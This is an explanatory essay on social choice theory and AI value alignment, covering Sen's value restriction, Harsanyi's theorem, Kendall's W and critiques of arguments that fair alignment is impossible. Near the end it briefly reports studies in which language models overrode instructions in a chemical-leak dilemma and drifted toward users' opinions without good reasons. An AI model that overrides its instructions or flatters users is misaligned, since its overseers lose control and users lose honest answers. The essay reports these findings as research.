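Sen generalised the condition in 1966, and for three actions the proof is short. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one agent, so somebody prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks A, B, C. By the same reasoning, somebody ranks B, C, A and somebody else ranks C, A, B. Between them, these agents put every action in every position. If there is an action that nobody puts first, or nobody puts last, or nobody puts in the middle, the cycle cannot occur. Sen called this value restriction. It covers single-peaked preferences,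 but also a divisive action, such as a superblock that everybody ranks either first or last. With more than three actions, the condition must hold for every set of three. (If the number of agents is even, ties can still spoil the order. If one agent ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, A, B, then A beats B but both tie with C.)

The three bus agents put every action in every position, so they fail the condition completely.

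A very small group can easily pass the test by chance. Three agents who ranked three actions at random would have single-peaked preferences 78% of the time, because they fail only if each puts a different action last. For nine agents, the figure is about 8%. In a large society, failing the test means little, because almost every possible ranking will have at least one supporter. A few exceptions cannot reverse any majority if they number fewer than the narrowest majority margin among everyone else.

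Shared interpretations also help. Suppose everyone in the town accepted agent 1's marks for the bus proposals and differed only in their weights. Everyone would prefer electric buses to the new route. Residents would prefer cheaper fares to the new route if they gave fairness a weight above 0.4, and to electric buses if that weight was above two-thirds. With two values, each comparison can switch only once as the weight of fairness rises, so the resident with the median weight is always on the majority's side. That resident's ranking is therefore the majority ranking, which rules out a cycle. The cycle in the original example came from agent 3's different idea of fairness.

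This guarantee does not hold for three values. If three residents each care about a different value, and those values rank the actions A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, the cycle returns even though everyone accepts the same marks.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities

Agents who give scores as well as rankings have another possible route to a single order. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it accepts these premises:

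- Each agent's preferences between lotteries (options with uncertain results) follow expected utility theory, so the value of a lottery is the average of its results' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- The group's preferences follow the same theory.
- If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.

If the group must also prefer whatever some members prefer and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

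To see why the result is a sum, suppose one option gives two agents utilities of 6 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 6. A coin toss between the options gives each agent an expected utility of 4. The group's utility for the toss must also be halfway between its utilities for the two options, because the group follows expected utility theory too. The indifference premise means that the group's utility depends only on the agents' utilities. Since averaging the agents' utilities always averages the group's utility, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant.

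Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's premise about the group. If a group is indifferent between giving a kidney to one patient and giving it to another, Harsanyi's premises imply that it is also indifferent between choosing either patient directly and tossing a coin to decide. Many people think the coin toss is fairer.

The agents' scores must also be utilities that reflect how they would choose between gambles. Agent 1 scored cheaper fares 6.9, electric buses 6.6 and the new route 3.9. These scores are such utilities only if agent 1 would be indifferent between getting the electric buses for certain and taking a 90% chance of cheaper fares with a 10% chance of the new route. Marks out of ten in a survey do not show whether an agent would be indifferent between these options.

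The theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling an agent's utilities and halving its weight gives the same group ranking, so the numbers have no natural scale. In the bus example, doubling agent 3's scores before adding changed the winner. Both totals are weighted sums of the kind Harsanyi describes, and choosing between them requires the comparison between people that Sen's result showed to be missing. Equal weights may also be unfair. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that a system may affect some people much more than others, that those less affected may deserve less consideration, and that a rule can treat everyone alike by ignoring them all.

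The argument fails if agents disagree about probabilities. The two residents who both wanted to close a street might have disagreed about what would happen. Resident 1 expects a safer street and ruined shops, worth 1 to resident 1 and −1 to resident 2. Resident 2 expects the opposite. If the town gives resident 1's utility a weight of a and resident 1's forecast a probability of p, the closure scores (2a − 1) × (2p − 1), while better lighting scores 0.4. The town can follow the residents' unanimous preference only if it sides strongly with the same resident on both utility and forecast, for example with a and p both at 0.9, which gives 0.64. If it weights the residents' utilities equally, the closure scores 0 whatever the value of p. Mongin questioned whether such unanimity deserves respect in the first place.

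### How far the agents are from the ranking

A consistent order can still be a poor description of the people behind it. Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance, measures how closely a whole group's rankings agree. Add up each action's positions over the agents, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. With m agents and n actions,

W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

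which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if all the actions have the same total. We can also average Kendall's tau between the group's order and each agent's own.

The table compares two invented groups of ten agents, who rank four actions.

| | Mild disagreement | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' rankings | 4 × A, B, C, D; 3 × B, A, C, D; 3 × A, B, D, C | 6 × A, B, C, D; 4 × D, C, B, A |
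| Majority order | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Position totals for A / B / C / D | 13 / 17 / 33 / 37 | 22 / 24 / 26 / 28 |
| Kendall's W | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Average tau with the majority order | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Average tau if two rankings describe the group | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Both groups have the same majority order. In the first group, it is at most one swap away from any agent's ranking. In the second, it matches six agents' rankings exactly and is the reverse of the other four's. No agent in the second group has a tau close to the average of 0.20, so the individual values are worth plotting. They also distinguish two opposing camps from a group that disagrees in all directions. W can't distinguish these cases, because it is 0 both for two equal and opposite camps and for a group whose members hold every possible ranking in equal numbers.

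The last row gives a practical test of whether one ranking is enough. Adding a second ranking barely improves the description of the first group but greatly improves that of the second. The gain is usually less clear with real data, as it was for the European countries and the train passengers.

Marks need a similar check. In the town divided over private cars, everybody was 3 points from the average of 4, and the scale allows no larger typical gap. If fifty people had given the car 5 and fifty had given it 3, the average would also have been 4, but everybody would have been only 1 point from it.

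Statistical significance is a poor measure of how close the rankings are. The usual test multiplies W by m × (n − 1) and compares the result with a threshold, which is about 7.8 for four actions. The two camps score 1.2, so their agreement is not significant. A city of 1,000 people split in the same proportions would also have a W of 0.04 but would score 120, which is highly significant, even though 400 residents would want the reverse of the majority order.

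### Changing the rule, the weights or a few votes

Sometimes the choice of rule doesn't matter. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of dividing a cake among five people who differ only in how hungry they are. Utilitarian, egalitarian and Rawlsian rules would all give the largest slice to the hungriest person and the smallest to the least hungry, though the exact sizes could presumably still differ. The paper excludes such cases from its experiments because they are too easy to reveal differences between moral theories, but a town making a decision benefits when the rules agree.

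But agreement between rules doesn't show that a ranking would survive a few people changing their minds. Majority voting, the Borda count and the Kemeny rule all return A, B, C, D for both groups in the table. In the divided group, if two people in the larger camp changed sides, all three rules would return D, C, B, A. In the group with mild disagreement, two agents changing their minds could at most produce ties under majority voting, between A and B or between C and D.

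The ranking of the three services has a similar weakness. Voting, averaging, the agreement weights and TOPSIS with equal weights all rank S2 first. But under TOPSIS, S1 overtakes S2 if the weight of time rises from 0.20 to about 0.30 and the other four values share the rest equally. These weights are well inside the limits that the stakeholders accepted.

If the rules produce different rankings, more computation won't settle which one to use. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) describe how to combine values as a moral and social question rather than an optimisation problem. They also warn that consensus is not guaranteed even within a single community.

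The people surveyed may also differ from the people the ranking is meant to represent, so a high W among a few hundred annotators shows only that those annotators agree. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise from the annotators to a wider population, as well as to new prompts and new answers.

### The claim that fair alignment is impossible

Some researchers now argue that no single system can fairly serve people with different values. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, write that fair alignment of one system with several stakeholders is "impossible as such". They credit the argument to a manuscript by Henselmans, Libert and two co-authors, *Unified AI alignment is impossible*. The Aithos Foundation, to which all three belong, makes the broader claim that applying a single value system universally is "both impossible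 and undesirable". (The second half is a moral judgement, which no impossibility proof could establish.)

Libert and colleagues say that "Sen-style paradoxes" cannot arise if all the stakeholders want the same option and every relevant authority permits it. This suggests that their argument draws on Sen's liberal paradox, in which weak Pareto conflicts with giving each person a private sphere.

Sen's example has one copy of a scandalous book and two people, a prude and a libertine. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Each person should decide whether he reads the book, so the libertine reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. But both people prefer the prude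 reading it to the libertine reading it, which completes a cycle.

*Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, a newsletter essay, applies this to AI systems. In its example, a person wants to paint her walls pink although her neighbours would prefer white. Users may expect an AI system to respect such harmless choices, but the essay concludes that no system can do so for several people while also satisfying the Pareto condition.

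Sen's theorem assumes an unrestricted domain, meaning that a rule must work for every possible set of preferences. He proved that no rule can do this, but many sets of preferences cause no conflict. In the book example, the conflict arises because each person cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. If people care mainly about their own walls, a system can let each of them choose the colour without creating a paradox. The theorem is a serious warning for a system that must handle whatever preferences its users have, but it does not show that a particular group will fail to agree, such as a town's residents choosing a bus route.

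A more explicit argument comes from Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*. Each group judges every action in a given situation as acceptable or unacceptable, and a policy is universally aligned if every group accepts every action it might take. The argument assumes that:

1. each group's judgements are consistent;
2. in at least one situation, one group accepts an action that another group rejects;
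3. the system cannot escape by refusing to act, which the formula expresses as a requirement that at least one group accepts each action it takes.

Habib and colleagues conclude that no single policy can be aligned with all the groups.

As written, these assumptions do not imply the conclusion. Suppose a system picks one dish for a shared meal. One group accepts pork and lentils, and the other accepts only lentils. The groups disagree about pork, so all the assumptions hold, but serving lentils is universally aligned. The argument needs a further premise, that in some situation no action is acceptable to everyone. Habib and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they call the groups' moral frameworks "irreconcilably disjoint". The conclusion follows from that premise. The more interesting question is then how often such situations occur, which their paper does not measure.

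They then consider a stronger disagreement, in which each of N groups accepts only its own favourite action. They argue that a policy that maximises welfare chooses each favourite with probability 1/N and is therefore misaligned with every group. But if welfare is the expected number of groups whose favourite the system chooses, every policy that picks only favourites has a welfare of 1. Always choosing the first group's favourite produces as much welfare as choosing each favourite with equal probability, and it is perfectly aligned with that group. The equal probabilities follow from a requirement to treat the groups equally, not from maximising welfare.

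The last version of the argument is the most useful because it allows degrees of acceptance. Each group values its favourite action at 1 and every other action at ε, and is satisfied if the policy's expected value reaches a threshold τ. Choosing among the N favourites at random gives every group ε + (1 − ε)/N, so none is satisfied if N is greater than (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). When τ is 0.5, three groups are too many if ε is 0.2, since each gets 0.47, but the policy can satisfy up to eleven groups if ε is 0.45, and any number if ε is at least 0.5. Whether the policy satisfies the groups therefore depends less on the size of the society than on how much people dislike one another's favourites.

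This version also leaves out compromises, because each group gives the same low value to everything except its favourite. If we add an action that every group values at 0.7, a policy that always chooses it satisfies everybody at a threshold of 0.5. That action would also win the Borda count if at least three groups had different favourites. Habib and colleagues have shown that a single policy fails when groups are strongly attached to different actions and no compromise exists, but not that societies are generally like this. They recommend testing how systems handle minority disagreement. They also recommend collecting sets of acceptable answers instead of only pairwise choices, which would at least reveal the compromises that exist.

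King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) reports a similar-sounding claim that perfect AI alignment is mathematically impossible. That claim concerns misalignment between AI systems and humans, which could arise even if all humans agreed.

### Rankings that are good enough for one decision

Universal acceptance is a much higher standard than a council or a company usually has to meet. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) prefers to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. He would leave these questions to institutions that let affected people contest a system's objectives over time. *Fairness* (2023) similarly proposes a process that seeks agreements acceptable to one project's legitimate stakeholders, rather than results that are fair everywhere.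 It also sets minimum standards for the outcome, because participation does not prevent discrimination.

Narrowing the decision can make much of the disagreement irrelevant. In the group with mild disagreement, all ten agents put A and B above C and D. If the town has money for two of the four actions, they all choose A and B, however they order the actions within each pair. People may also find it easier to agree about what to avoid. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that nearly everyone might agree that certain outcomes are worse than the present situation, even without agreeing on what would be best.

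One could therefore rank only what people agree on and leave the rest open. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the system must still pick one option when it acts. It then has to use hidden weights, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a human every time, which is impractical at scale. The objection applies if the town can afford only one action and must choose between A and B, but not if it can afford two. So it helps to find out which choice is needed before trying to settle the full order.

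Some decisions don't need a common ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that if a system has little effect on anyone except its user, little is lost by giving each person a separate system that follows their goals, perhaps with shared minimum safety standards. This argument applies to a personal travel app but not to the bus network.

A good ranking is also of little use if a system applies it erratically. Libert and colleagues tested nine language models on three dilemmas, including a chemical leak that a model could contain only by overriding its instructions. Morally irrelevant changes in wording shifted the rate at which a model took a particular action by up to 99 percentage points. No model behaved consistently in all three dilemmas.

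### Showing the disagreement

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that combining values is not enough, because users also need to see where people disagree. A chatbot that adapts to each user may express a wide range of views overall, even though each user hears only their own. Vishwarupe and colleagues want chatbots to mark the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position because of reasons instead of pressure.

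Their small test used 198 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o. On contested questions, both models tended to move towards the user's opinion, and when they changed position, they seldom did so for good reasons. The researchers acknowledge that somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason, and that others can contest that decision. The test also doesn't show whether people who see the disagreement make better decisions or accept unwelcome ones more readily.

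A group making a shared decision still has to choose, even if it reports its members' disagreement. The town with two camps has to fund something, and acknowledging the four residents who wanted D will not get it for them. But the council could report, along with the ranking, that six residents put A first, four put it last, and the order would reverse if two of the six changed their minds. Residents could then see that A won a vote, and that the council has no grounds for calling it their common view.
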